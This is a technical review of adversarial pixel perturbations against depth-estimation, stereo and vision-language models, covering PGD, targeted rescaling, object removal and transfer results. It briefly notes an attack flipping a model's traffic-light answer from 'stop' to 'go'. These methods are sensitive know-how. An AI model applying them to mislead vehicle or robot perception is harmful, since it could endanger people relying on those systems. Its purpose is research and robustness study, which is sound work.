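# Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations Against Depth Estimation and 3D Reasoning in Vision Models

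## How small image changes mislead a network, and how a network estimates depth

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model err. In computer vision, it is a pattern added to an image's pixel values, usually too faint for a person to notice. Researchers first studied these patterns on classifiers, models that sort images into categories, where they cause wrong labels. The same method works on models that estimate geometry, such as the distance to the car ahead, the position of the camera, or the shape of a room. Vehicles and robots act on these estimates, so a vehicle will brake late if its model estimates that a car 20 m ahead is 30 m away.

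A faint pattern can shift a network's distance estimate by metres partly because hundreds of thousands of tiny changes can add up. Another reason may be that a flat picture only loosely constrains distance.

### The attack as an optimization problem

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour picture 640 pixels wide and 192 high has 640 × 192 × 3 = 368,640 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Researchers usually scale these values to run from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004.

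In this section, x is the image, δ the perturbation and f the model. The attacker first fixes a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any single value. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight levels on the 0–255 scale. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use the budget to define the attacker's power. They chose this per-value limit as a workable stand-in for visual similarity, but conceded that better ones were needed. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) also lists limits on how many values may change.

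The attacker then needs a loss L, a number that measures how far the output lies from some reference. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong answer, so the reference is the correct depth map y and the attacker looks for the δ within budget that maximizes L(f(x + δ), y). In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a depth map t as the reference and looks for the δ within the same budget that minimizes L(f(x + δ), t). In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) set t to a chosen distance inside one object's outline and to the true depth everywhere else, so that a car, for example, appears farther away while the road's depth is unchanged. They also formulated the universal attack, in which one fixed δ has to raise the average loss over many images.

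A classifier's probabilities sum to one, so an attack that lowers the probability of the right label raises the others, but an attack can push a depth value in either direction without limit. Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, found that a method from image segmentation, which pushes the output away from the original prediction and towards the target, overshot the target depth. They kept only the pull towards the target, minimizing the absolute difference between predicted and target depth divided by the target depth. Averaged over the pixels, this is the absolute relative error, and a low value means that the targeted attack succeeded.

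The standard way to search for δ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the gradient of the loss. For each of the 368,640 values, the gradient gives how fast the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute weight updates in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. An untargeted attack then runs as follows.

1. Start with δ = 0, or with a random pattern inside the budget.
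2. Run x + δ through the model, compute the loss, and backpropagate to the pixels to get the gradient g.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, so that δ becomes δ + α · sign(g). Only the sign of the gradient counts, and a pixel with a weak influence moves as far as one with a strong influence.
4. Clip: set anything above ε back to ε and anything below −ε back to −ε, and keep x + δ between 0 and 1 so that it remains a valid image. This is the "projection".
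5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising or a set number of steps has passed.

In one line:

δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δₜ), y)), −ε, ε )

For a targeted attack, t replaces y and the plus before α becomes a minus. Variants are common; Wong and colleagues, for example, step along the gradient itself rather than its sign.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst pattern within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses fell within a narrow range. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from classifiers of small images, and they could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. A model that survives PGD has therefore passed a strong test but has not been proven robust. PGD remains the usual test. For example,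 *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) uses untargeted PGD against two open models that answer questions about images.

Step 2 requires the model's weights. Attacks with access to the weights are called white-box, and those without it are called black-box (some practitioners write open-box and closed-box, as in NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*). A black-box attacker can query the model many times and estimate the gradient from its outputs. The attacker can also compute the perturbation on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the closed one, and rely on transfer, which is when a perturbation works on a model it wasn't computed for.

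Some images altered to fool one network also fool others. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, distorted images of handwritten digits until one small network misclassified all of them. A similar network with narrower layers misclassified 20.3% of the same images, though it made no errors on images with random noise 1.5 times as large. A network of a different design misclassified only 2.7%. Transferred attacks are also weaker against models trained to resist attack. Mądry and colleagues' best classifier of small colour photographs kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks, which use the model's own parameters, and about 64% against attacks transferred from other models.

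### A linear model of depth

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of how many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a network's output, and a little arithmetic is enough to apply it to depth. Suppose a model outputs a single depth in metres, computed as a weighted sum of the 368,640 pixel values plus a constant. Each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, with some of each sign. The gradient of the depth with respect to a pixel value is then that value's weight.

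With a budget of 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 steps, an attacker can push the depth up by adding 0.01 wherever the weight is positive and subtracting 0.01 wherever it is negative. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 m to the depth, a hundredth of a millimetre. Together, the changes add 368,640 × 0.00001 m, or about 3.7 m.

If the sign of each change is instead chosen by a coin toss, every value still changes by exactly 0.01, but the contributions mostly cancel. The typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of their number, so the depth shifts by about 0.00001 m × √368,640, or 0.006 m, compared with about 3.7 m for the aligned pattern. A viewer would have trouble telling the two patterns apart.

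On this model, PGD with a step of 0.002 adds 0.74 m to the estimated depth each round. After five rounds, every value is at the edge of the budget, so clipping prevents further change and the depth stops rising. A single step of 0.01 would have the same effect. An attacker who wanted to add exactly one metre would need to change only about 69% of the values, each by one level.

The weight of 0.001 in this example was assumed because it gives convenient figures, not measured on a trained network. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs while the budget stays the same, but this holds only if the weights stay the same size as images get larger, which training does not guarantee. A real network also outputs 122,880 depths for a picture of this size, one for each pixel, and a single perturbation has to work for all of them at once.

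The main limitation of the linear account is that real networks are not linear. Their gradient changes as the image changes, so the best direction at the start of an attack may not be the best one halfway through. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account on classifiers and found that an image and its perturbed version do not lie in the same linear region of the network's function. The function also changed slope more often along the attack direction than along a random one. Mądry and colleagues observed that perturbations moved away from the initial gradient as the budget grew. Many small steps therefore work better than one large step. In *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks*, Hu and Okatani (2019) attacked an indoor depth network with a budget of 0.05. One step raised its root-mean-square error from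 0.555 to 1.055, and ten steps raised it to 1.465, whereas the two attacks would have been equally effective on a linear model. The linear example explains why a perturbation's direction matters much more than its size, but it should not be taken as a full explanation of the networks' weakness, whose cause researchers still dispute.

### Why one image does not fix depth

An object of height H at distance Z appears in a camera image with height h = f · H / Z, where f is the focal length of the lens in pixels. With f = 700, a car 1.5 m tall at 15 m covers 70 pixels, and so does a toy car 15 cm tall at 1.5 m. If every length in the scene shrinks tenfold, including distances, the image does not change, so the image alone cannot reveal the scene's scale. In *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*, an early neural approach to depth estimation, Eigen, Puhrsch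 and Fergus (2014) identify this overall scale as a large source of uncertainty. They add an error measure that ignores scale and scores only the depth relations within the scene. Depth is ambiguous in other ways too, because a pixel fixes only the direction of a ray and the surface could lie anywhere along it. A painted backdrop can therefore look like a real street.

A single-image network estimates depth using regularities in its training data. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) lists the pictorial cues that single images usually contain, including an object's apparent size and its vertical position. Each of these two cues gives a distance when combined with another known quantity. If the car is known to be 1.5 m tall, its height of 70 pixels puts it 15 m away. If the camera is known to be 1.5 m above a flat road, a tyre that touches the road 70 pixels below the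 horizon is also 15 m away. Placing that contact point ten pixels too high, at 60 instead of 70, would change the estimate to 17.5 m. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests much newer models on the same two cues, using scenes in which a cue contradicts the true depth.

*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) calls depth estimation from a single image "essentially an ill-posed problem" and infers that networks for it should be inherently vulnerable. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, since classifiers also fail under perturbation even though their task has no comparable ambiguity.

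A second camera lets a network estimate depth without assuming how large a car is. In a stereo pair, a point appears shifted sideways between the left and right images. This shift, the disparity, is d = f · B / Z, where B is the distance between the cameras. Because B is known in metres, the formula gives depth in metres. With the same lens and cameras half a metre apart, a point at 15 m shifts by about 23 pixels and a point at 50 m by 7. The network still has to find the same point in both images, and a small matching error changes the estimated depth more for distant points. Underestimating the shift by one pixel turns 50 m into 58 m, but 15 m into only 15.7 m.

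Stereo can also help a single-image network during training. Wong and colleagues point out that networks trained on video learn depth only up to an unknown scale, while those trained on stereo pairs predict depth in metres, because the distance between the training cameras is known. A stereo-trained network still receives only one image in use, so its sense of scale comes from the particular camera rig used in training.

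Matching points across several views taken from unknown positions determines the shape of the scene and the path of the camera, but not their overall scale. If the scene and the camera's path shrink by the same factor, every image stays the same. One known length is enough to fix the scale.

Four kinds of model use these sources of information. A monocular depth network takes one image and outputs a distance for every pixel. A stereo network takes a left and a right image and outputs a disparity for every pixel. A feed-forward reconstruction model takes several images and outputs the camera positions and the 3D scene in one pass, without optimizing for each scene. A vision-language model combines an image and a question, such as which of two objects is nearer, into one sequence and answers in text. Many of these models start from a backbone, a pretrained image network whose features serve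 several tasks. Jain and colleagues note that multimodal models can inherit the weaknesses of the pretrained encoders inside them.

PGD applies to all four, since an attacker needs only a loss whose gradients can be computed back to the pixels. For a vision-language model, the loss can simply be the difference between the scores of two words. NVIDIA used this loss to change a model's answer about a red traffic light from "stop" to "go" within 20 steps.

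### Early history

Szegedy and colleagues posted their finding on image classifiers in December 2013 and presented it the following year. They fixed a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce it, whereas PGD limits the size of the change and maximizes the error. With changes averaging 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, they got AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, to label a series of photographs "ostrich". Their search was slow, and within a year Goodfellow and colleagues had replaced it with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. With ε at 0.1, it made a classifier of small colour photographs wrong 87% of the time. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) then showed that one fixed pattern could fool a classifier on most natural images and often fooled other networks too. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues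 made PGD, an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, the reference attack.

Most attacks on depth estimation date from 2020, but the first appeared slightly earlier. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) applied a universal pattern to Monodepth, a single-image network for driving scenes. In the version with the ResNet-50 backbone, the absolute relative error rose from 0.133 to 0.380, worse than the 0.361 from always predicting the training set's average depth. Random noise raised the error only to 0.134. Hu and Okatani wrote in November 2019 that they knew of no earlier report on depth, so the 2018 result was evidently not widely known. In 2020, attacks began to target specific errors instead of just increasing the overall error. Zhang and colleagues and Wong and colleagues moved individual objects in the depth map, and Yamanaka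 and colleagues did so with a visible patch.

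## Changing what a single-image depth network sees

Wong and colleagues ran the most varied of the 2020 targeted attacks on single-image depth. Most of their experiments attacked Monodepth2, the successor to Monodepth. They used the stereo-trained version because it outputs metres, which gives "10% farther" a definite meaning. They tested on 200 street scenes from KITTI, a public data set recorded from a car with stereo cameras and a laser scanner. These scenes come with outlines of individual cars and people, which an attacker needs to target just one. The team shrank each image to 640 × 192 pixels and tried four perturbation budgets: 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02.

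### Choosing the wrong answer

The attacker builds the target map t from the network's own output on the clean image. To push the whole scene 10% farther away, for example, the attacker multiplies every predicted depth by 1.1. Success therefore means agreement with an altered version of the network's prediction, and the laser measurements play no part in the score. At each pixel, the loss is the relative difference described earlier:

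|f(x + δ) − t| / t

Dividing the error by the depth t makes a 1 m error at 10 m count as much as a 5 m error at 50 m. The team ran 500 steps per image, which took about 12 seconds on a consumer graphics card of the time. Running 800 or 1,000 steps improved the results little.

Wong and colleagues first tried Dense Adversarial Generation, a method borrowed from segmentation. It overshot because it pushed the output away from the original depth as well as pulling it towards the target. Suppose a pixel is at 20 m, the attacker wants 22 m, and the attack minimizes the relative distance from 22 m minus the relative distance from 20 m. At 22 m, the loss is 0 − 2/20 = −0.10. At 30 m, it is 8/22 − 10/20, or about −0.14, and at 40 m it is about −0.18. The loss keeps falling beyond 22 m, so the optimizer goes past the target. In the tests, this method consistently ended farther from the target than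 an attack that only pulled the output towards it.

### Rescaling the scene

Rescaling changes only the distances and keeps the layout. Without an attack, the error would be about 5% for a 5% shift and 9 to 11% for a 10% shift, because the original depth is that far from the target. With the smallest budget, 0.002, Wong and colleagues got within about 1% of the 5% targets and 3% of the 10% targets, so even this budget achieved most of the requested shift. With a budget of 0.02, they came within about 0.5% of all four targets.

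With a perturbation budget of 0.002, the attack could rescale the scene by about 15%, and with 0.005 by about 20%, after which each further 5% of requested scaling added about 4% to the error. At 0.02, it reached 30% in either direction with about 1% error. A 30% increase would move a car from 20 m to 26 m in the network's prediction. The attack also reached 45% with an average error below 2%, but the results varied much more from image to image. For these larger shifts, making the scene appear farther away generally worked better than making it appear closer.

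The perturbations lay mostly along object boundaries and on the road, and Wong and colleagues concluded that the network relies heavily on edges to judge scale. In Hu and Okatani's earlier indoor attack, the perturbations looked random and bore no visible relation to the pixels that matter most for depth. The step rule may explain part of this difference. Hu and Okatani stepped by the sign of the gradient, whereas Wong and colleagues' rule leaves unimportant pixels nearly unchanged.

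The perturbations also combined in a fairly regular way. When Wong and colleagues added the perturbation for "10% closer" to the one for "10% farther", the two nearly cancelled, leaving the predicted depth close to the original. When they scaled a flip perturbation from zero to full strength, the predicted scene flipped gradually. Both results fit the linear account of adversarial perturbations better than one might expect, although the evidence is only a few example images.

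### Flips and the vertical-position rule

Mirroring the scene left to right is harder than rescaling it, because the attacker has to create surfaces where there are none and remove ones that exist. The attack worked with a budget of 0.02, but the perturbation was about twice as large in total as for a 10% rescaling (0.0326 against 0.0161). One white wall disappeared with surprisingly little change to the image. The perturbations were generally faint in white regions and strong in black ones, which the authors could not explain.

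The perturbations failed to turn the predicted scene upside down. Even at a perturbation size of 0.02, the error stayed at about 15%, and in the worst cases parts of the cars and the road remained at the bottom of the depth map. To find out why, Wong and colleagues gave the network unperturbed photographs turned upside down. It still placed the bottom half of the picture, now sky, close to the camera and the top half, now road and cars, far away. The network had evidently learned that things lower in the image are nearer, which is almost always true in driving footage.

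The order reversed indoors, where the team attacked VNL, a network trained with measured depth on the NYUv2 data set of rooms, and found its predictions easier to flip vertically than horizontally. Rooms vary more in layout, and a ceiling can be as near as a floor, so the network was less likely to learn the rule from its training data. This explanation is plausible, but the indoor and outdoor tests differed in network and type of training as well as data, and the indoor test covered only 20 images.

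In a further experiment, the target was the network's depth map for a different KITTI photograph rather than a flipped scene. At the 0.02 budget, cars vanished, trees replaced a road sign, walls appeared along open streets, and a city street became an open road. These perturbations were only slightly larger than those for the horizontal flip. The new scene may share no objects with the real one, but it comes from the same kind of footage, so its near surfaces are also at the bottom of the image. This also suggests that an attacker can invent objects more easily than change the layout that all the training images share.

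The rule weakened the attack, but it is hardly a defence, because a network that relies this heavily on vertical position will also misjudge scenes that break the pattern, even without an attack.

### One object at a time

For a driver, errors in the depth of a single object are more worrying when the rest of the scene looks correct. Wong and colleagues first tried to change the predicted depth of one category by 5% or 10% while keeping the original prediction for all other pixels. This worked well for vehicles and vegetation, where the results differed from the target by about 0.5% for a 5% shift and 1% for a 10% shift. For people and traffic signs, the errors were about 3% and 6%. If those errors are averages over the category's own pixels, less than half of the intended shift took place, since an unchanged prediction would give errors of about 5% and 10%. This may be partly because people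 and signs cover few pixels, but Wong and colleagues did not test that. They suggested that local changes are harder than global ones because the network's estimate for one region depends on the others.

To remove an object, they deleted its values from the target depth map and filled the hole by interpolating from the depths around its outline, so that the target plausibly continued the surface behind the object. This removed pedestrians, cyclists, cars and trucks from the predicted depth map. In one case, a truck and a car at the side of a highway disappeared while the cars in the middle remained. They also moved objects. A cyclist shifted sideways by about 8% of the image ended up in front of the camera car, and a truck shifted the other way appeared to be in the wrong lane. Vehicles moved up by about 42% of the image appeared to fly.

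The network will place a near object high in the image, as with the flying cars, if the rest of the scene keeps its usual order, but the vertical flip failed. The learned rule therefore seems to apply to the layout as a whole more than to each object. However, these are selected examples, and the paper gives no success rate for removing or moving objects.

After removing objects from the predicted depth map by perturbing the whole image, Wong and colleagues restricted the perturbation to test which changes were responsible. When only the object's own pixels could change, some people disappeared completely, but others lost only their outer parts. Perturbing only the pixels outside the object still removed parts of it.

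This is possible because a depth network combines information from a wide area to predict the depth at each pixel. The depth predicted for a pedestrian therefore has a nonzero gradient with respect to the pixels of the pavement and nearby buildings, and the attacker can follow that gradient. The paper raises the possibility of a billboard that makes a car vanish. Its result falls short of that, since the perturbation could cover everything outside the object, the removal was only partial, and the examples were people, not cars. The result does rule out the simple defence of checking only the object's own pixels for tampering.

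### Whether a saved image keeps the perturbation

All of these numbers apply to an attacker who gives the network exact decimal values. Saving the image to an ordinary file rounds each value to a whole level, which affects the four budgets very differently.

| Budget | In 8-bit levels | Whole-level changes inside the budget | Largest rescaling in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.51 | none | about 15% |
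| 0.005 | 1.28 | 1 level | about 20% |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | up to 2 levels | 30%, error under 5% |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | up to 5 levels | 30%, error about 1% |

A budget of 0.002 allows a change of at most 0.51 levels, so the original is the only whole-level image within it. If the attacker rounds anyway, changes smaller than half a level vanish, and those at the limit grow to a full level, almost twice the budget. The rounded image might still mislead the network, but this would no longer be the attack that was measured. At 0.005, rounding leaves each value one level higher, one level lower or unchanged.

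Perturbations at the two larger budgets should survive rounding. Rounding adds an error of at most half a level, which is a tenth of the limit at 0.02, and these errors are close to random, so their effects on the output should mostly cancel. Wong and colleagues did not test rounding, but they did blur the perturbed images, which is probably harsher. At 0.02, the depth still came within about 3% of the 10% targets. This matched the unblurred result at 0.002, so the attacker needed ten times the budget to offset the blur.

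Lossy compression such as JPEG discards fine detail by design. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, a 2024 study of visible patches, the depth error stayed above 10 m in most cases after JPEG compression, reduced bit depth and other treatments. A patch can use the full range of colours, so this is weak evidence about changes of five levels. The KITTI originals measure about 1242 × 375 pixels, so a perturbation computed on the 640 × 192 version fits only that version. An attacker who controls the original file would have to include the shrinking step in the optimization.

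Changing pixel values by up to five levels out of 255 is hard to see. Wong and colleagues showed 28 people 40 pairs of images and asked whether the two images in each pair were the same. In half of the pairs, one image was perturbed with a budget of 0.02, or about five levels. On average, people spotted one of the 20 perturbed images.

### Moving a car from 20 metres to 80

Zhang and colleagues tested how far an attack could push an object's estimated distance. They set a target distance of 100 m for cars, people and riders nearer than 50 m, and allowed a perturbation budget of 16 levels, about three times the largest budget above. They attacked four depth networks with different image encoders, using KITTI images. The table gives the average estimated distance of the targeted objects in metres.

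| Encoder | Clean image | One step | Twenty steps with momentum | Best result with a perturbation from another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.8 | 23.5 | 72.4 | 25.3 |
| VGG-16 | 20.6 | 24.6 | 76.5 | 27.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 79.8 | 35.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 21.3 | 31.1 | 56.7 | 25.6 |

With momentum, each step follows a running total of past gradients, which steadies the search. Twenty such steps moved objects from about 20 m to between 57 m and 80 m, or 2.7 to 3.8 times their original distance. A single step using the full budget barely moved them. This gap between one step and many is much wider than the one Hu and Okatani found when they aimed only to raise the error. Moving a small region to a chosen depth while keeping the rest unchanged seems to require steps that change direction along the way.

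In a single image, Zhang and colleagues also changed a car's estimated distance from 11.4 m to various values between 4.4 m and 80.8 m, which they describe as moving an object to an arbitrary distance. Their average score covers only the pixels of the targeted object. Their evidence that the rest of the scene stayed in place is a set of pictures in which, for example, a nearby pole keeps its depth. Wong and colleagues scored the whole depth map, so they measured how precisely an attacker can control the scene, while Zhang and colleagues measured how far a single object can be moved.

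The same team's universal perturbations were much weaker than its untargeted perturbations made for individual images. The best universal attack on depth alone raised the networks' root-mean-square error from a little over 4 m to between 7.2 and 7.5 m, compared with 25 to 42 m for the per-image attacks. Attacking a segmentation network at the same time increased the error to between 8.6 and 9.8 m, which the team attributes to the extra information in the segmentation task. However, the version with many steps and no momentum became less effective when the second task was added.

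### Corrupting the features instead of the depth

Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020), in *Monocular Depth Estimators*, attacked a network's internal feature maps, the grids of numbers it computes between image and output, without choosing a target depth. Their loss, deep feature annihilation, multiplies each activation for the clean image by the matching activation for the attacked image. The attacker minimizes the variance of these products, layer by layer.

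For example, a layer might have two activations, 1 and 9. Multiplying each activation by its original value gives 1 × 1 = 1 and 9 × 9 = 81 before the attack, with a variance of 1,600. If the perturbation turns both activations into 3, the products become 3 and 27, and the variance falls to 144. Because the weak and strong activations are now equal, the layer no longer distinguishes what it did before, and later layers have little information for building a depth map. The method requires a copy of the network but no measured depth.

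Mathew and colleagues trained a separate network on more than 45,000 KITTI frames to produce one fixed pattern for each of six depth networks. At a budget of 0.01, or two and a half levels, the patterns raised the root-mean-square error by 1 to 3%. They raised it by 25 to 101% at 0.05 and by 75 to 234% at 0.1. Patterns made for each image were more effective at 0.05, raising the error by 70 to 171%. The two larger budgets are about 13 and 25 levels, well beyond what Wong and colleagues showed to their 28 viewers, so the claim that these changes are invisible has to be tested separately.

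Mathew and colleagues argue that attacking only the final output does little to a depth network. Wong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues contradict this, since both attacked the output and changed it a lot. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Mathew and colleagues compared their method with a single-step attack. At a budget of 0.05, that attack raised the error by 7 to 26%, far less than their own method did, but at 0.01 it was often as strong or stronger. For Monodepth2 at 0.01, it raised the error by 12%, against 3% for the feature attack on individual images. Without a many-step attack on the output, we can't tell whether corrupting features works better or one step is too few.

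### Transfer between depth networks

The 2020 results on transfer are discouraging for an attacker who lacks the network's weights and wants one particular wrong depth. Wong and colleagues computed rescaling perturbations for Monodepth, Monodepth2 and PackNet, which instead uses three-dimensional convolutions, and found that none carried over. Even between the two Monodepth versions, transfer got worse as the budget grew. They suggested that a larger perturbation overfits by exploiting more details specific to one network.

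When they optimized a single perturbation against both Monodepth versions together, however, it fooled each network as well as a perturbation made for that network alone, at every budget. Adding the two separate perturbations also worked at a budget of 0.002 but was less effective at larger budgets. They suggest that attacking an array of likely models might eventually produce a perturbation that transfers to any of them. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it used two related networks with similar designs and training losses, both available to the attacker. They did not test whether a perturbation computed on several networks would also fool one left out of the optimization.

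Zhang and colleagues also found that targeted perturbations transferred weakly between networks. In the best case, the second network placed objects at about 21 m at 35.5 m, or 1.7 times as far away, and most transfers changed the distance by a quarter or less. Untargeted perturbations, which don't aim for a particular wrong answer, transferred better, and the iterated attacks raised the error of other networks to between 1.3 and 4 times its clean value. At a budget of 0.05, the transferred patterns of Mathew and colleagues raised the error by only 2 to 18%, though their paper describes them as successful on every network.

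Attacks that queried the target network did no better than attacks transferred from another network. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, a 2024 study, an attack using 5,000 queries to Monodepth2 caused an average error of 0.92 m, while PGD with access to the weights and a budget of 0.1 caused 11.7 m. In 2020, Wong and colleagues concluded that "we are safe for now" because their attacks neither transferred nor ran in real time. Their attacks took twelve seconds per frame on 2020 hardware, which is weak reassurance today. The lack of targeted transfer was a better argument, but the evidence for it comes from a handful of convolutional networks trained on driving footage.

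### Newer depth models

Very little of this work has been repeated on the models people now use. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, a September 2026 survey, describes a shift to depth foundation models, which are large networks trained on varied data, in the latest cases tens of millions of images. The Depth Anything family is the best known. As of October 2026, no published study appears to be devoted to white-box pixel perturbations against Depth Anything, so the rescaling, flipping and removal experiments of 2020 appear to have no modern counterpart.

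The nearest evidence is indirect, because it comes from two papers that focus mainly on defences rather than on how well an attacker can control the predicted scene. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence on six tasks, including single-image depth estimation. Wong and Soatto, two of the 2020 authors, also worked on it. The defence recovers up to 68.3% of the depth accuracy lost to an attack, measured by squared relative error. *Dithering Defense* (2026) measures indoor depth accuracy under attacks on DINOv2, the backbone on which Depth Anything builds.

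Other recent work has changed the scene or the camera. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, projected computed light patterns onto real objects and made parts of them disappear from the depth map. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) varies object pose, camera, materials and lighting without an attacker. In a 2025 student project at Carnegie Mellon University, some camera rotations reduced Depth Anything V2's average score on a standard accuracy measure, the share of pixels with nearly correct depth, by about 25%. A model's sensitivity to rotation doesn't establish how well it resists computed perturbations, so these results cannot replace the missing ones.

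Chawla and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers in Unsupervised Structure-from-Motion*, came closest to repeating the flip attacks on a newer type of network. They compared convolutional depth networks with transformers, which relate every part of an image to every other part and now underlie most large vision models. Averaged over perturbation budgets of 1, 2 and 4 levels, the horizontal flip raised the root-mean-square error of the convolutional network from about 4.9 to 7.9 m, and that of the transformer from about 4.8 to 7.4 m. The vertical flip raised the errors to 7.4 and 6.8 m, respectively. The transformer was a little harder to fool in both cases, but still clearly vulnerable.

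Chawla and colleagues' untargeted attack made the transformers look much stronger than that. On KITTI, it raised the best one's error only from 4.5 to 5.8 m at a budget of 16 levels. With the same budget, step size and number of steps, Zhang and colleagues had raised the error of their networks from about 4 m to as much as 42 m. The two studies attacked different networks, but Zhang and colleagues also maximized the depth error itself, whereas Chawla and colleagues maximized the training loss, which compares the appearance of images and involves depth only indirectly. Maximizing the depth error would probably have done more damage, so the small rise is weak evidence of robustness.

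The basic versions of Depth Anything predict relative depth, which leaves the overall scale open, so the 2020 attack that moves everything 10% farther would apply only to the versions adapted to output metres. Removing a pedestrian or reordering near and far objects would make sense for both. The vertical flip is harder to predict. If the driving networks resisted it because their training images all had the road at the bottom, a model trained on more varied pictures might rely less on that pattern, making its predictions easier to flip. The indoor result suggests this, but nobody seems to have tested it.

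## Fooling stereo networks that compare two images

The attacks on single-image networks exploited assumptions about scale and layout. A stereo network has less to infer, since its second camera fixes the scale. For this reason, the first team to try faint perturbations on stereo networks, in 2020, found it surprising that the attacks succeeded.

### From pixels to metres

Depth is Z = f · B / d, where d is the disparity. KITTI's cameras have a focal length f of about 721 pixels and a baseline B (the distance between them) of 0.54 m, so f · B is about 389. A point at 10 m shifts by 38.9 pixels between the two images, and a point at 50 m by only 7.8.

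Suppose the network finds a disparity that is e pixels too small. Its depth estimate becomes f · B / (d − e), and replacing d with f · B / Z gives the error in metres:

Z′ − Z = e · Z² / (f · B − e · Z)

When e is small, the last term has little effect and the error grows roughly with the square of the distance. Losing one pixel of disparity causes a depth error of 0.26 m at 10 m and 7.4 m at 50 m, which is 28 times as much for five times the distance.

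| True distance | Disparity (pixels) | Estimate, 1 pixel too small | Estimate, 3 pixels too small | Estimate, 3 pixels too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 38.9 | 10.3 m | 10.8 m | 9.3 m |
| 20 m | 19.5 | 21.1 m | 23.6 m | 17.3 m |
| 50 m | 7.8 | 57.4 m | 81.3 m | 36.1 m |
| 80 m | 4.9 | 100.7 m | 208.6 m | 49.5 m |

To make everything appear 10% farther away, an attacker must reduce disparity by 3.5 pixels at 10 m but only 0.7 pixels at 50 m.

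The three-pixel columns matter because the usual score on KITTI, D1, is the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than three pixels and by more than 5% of the true value. This standard is strict for near points and loose for far ones. For a point 50 m away, an estimate of 80 m still counts as correct.

### What a stereo network computes

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages that most stereo networks share. First, one encoder turns both images into feature maps. The network then builds a cost volume, a table with a matching score for every pixel at every candidate disparity. Further layers smooth the table with evidence from neighbouring pixels. Finally, the network turns each pixel's scores into probabilities and uses them to take a weighted average of the candidate disparities.

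An attacker can exploit this averaging. If a pixel's true disparity is 20 pixels and the network assigns all its probability to that value, the KITTI formula gives a depth of 19.5 m. If a perturbation moves a fifth of the probability to a false match at 120 pixels, the average becomes 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 120 = 40 pixels, which gives 9.7 m. The estimated depth halves even though the true match still has 80% of the probability.

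Most of the experiments use three networks, which differ in how they compare the images. PSMNet stacks the left and right features together, and its later layers learn to compare them. DeepPruner has a similar design but adds an explicit search for similar features. AANet computes the correlation between left and right features directly. CREStereo, a later network, refines its disparity estimate from coarse to fine.

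### Perturbing both images of a pair

Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020), in *Stereopagnosia*, computed separate perturbations for the left and right images, each within the same budget. They attacked PSMNet, DeepPruner and AANet without aiming for a particular wrong depth, using the same four budgets, from 0.002 to 0.02, as the single-image study that two of them had worked on. They tested on 40 KITTI pairs shrunk to 640 × 256 pixels, which roughly halves every disparity. If the three-pixel threshold stayed the same, errors of nearly six pixels at full size would have counted as correct.

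Random noise within the same budgets had almost no effect. A single gradient step caused large errors, and forty steps made two of the networks fail completely. The table gives D1 in per cent.

| Network | Clean pair | One step, 0.002 | One step, 0.02 | Forty steps, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 3.3 | 38.1 | 97.3 | 100 |
| DeepPruner | 1.2 | 5.9 | 59.9 | 100 |
| AANet | 1.3 | 4.2 | 42.1 | about 87 |

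A one-step attack changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget. With a budget of 0.002, saving the image to an ordinary file would round each change up to a whole level, which would probably make the attack stronger.

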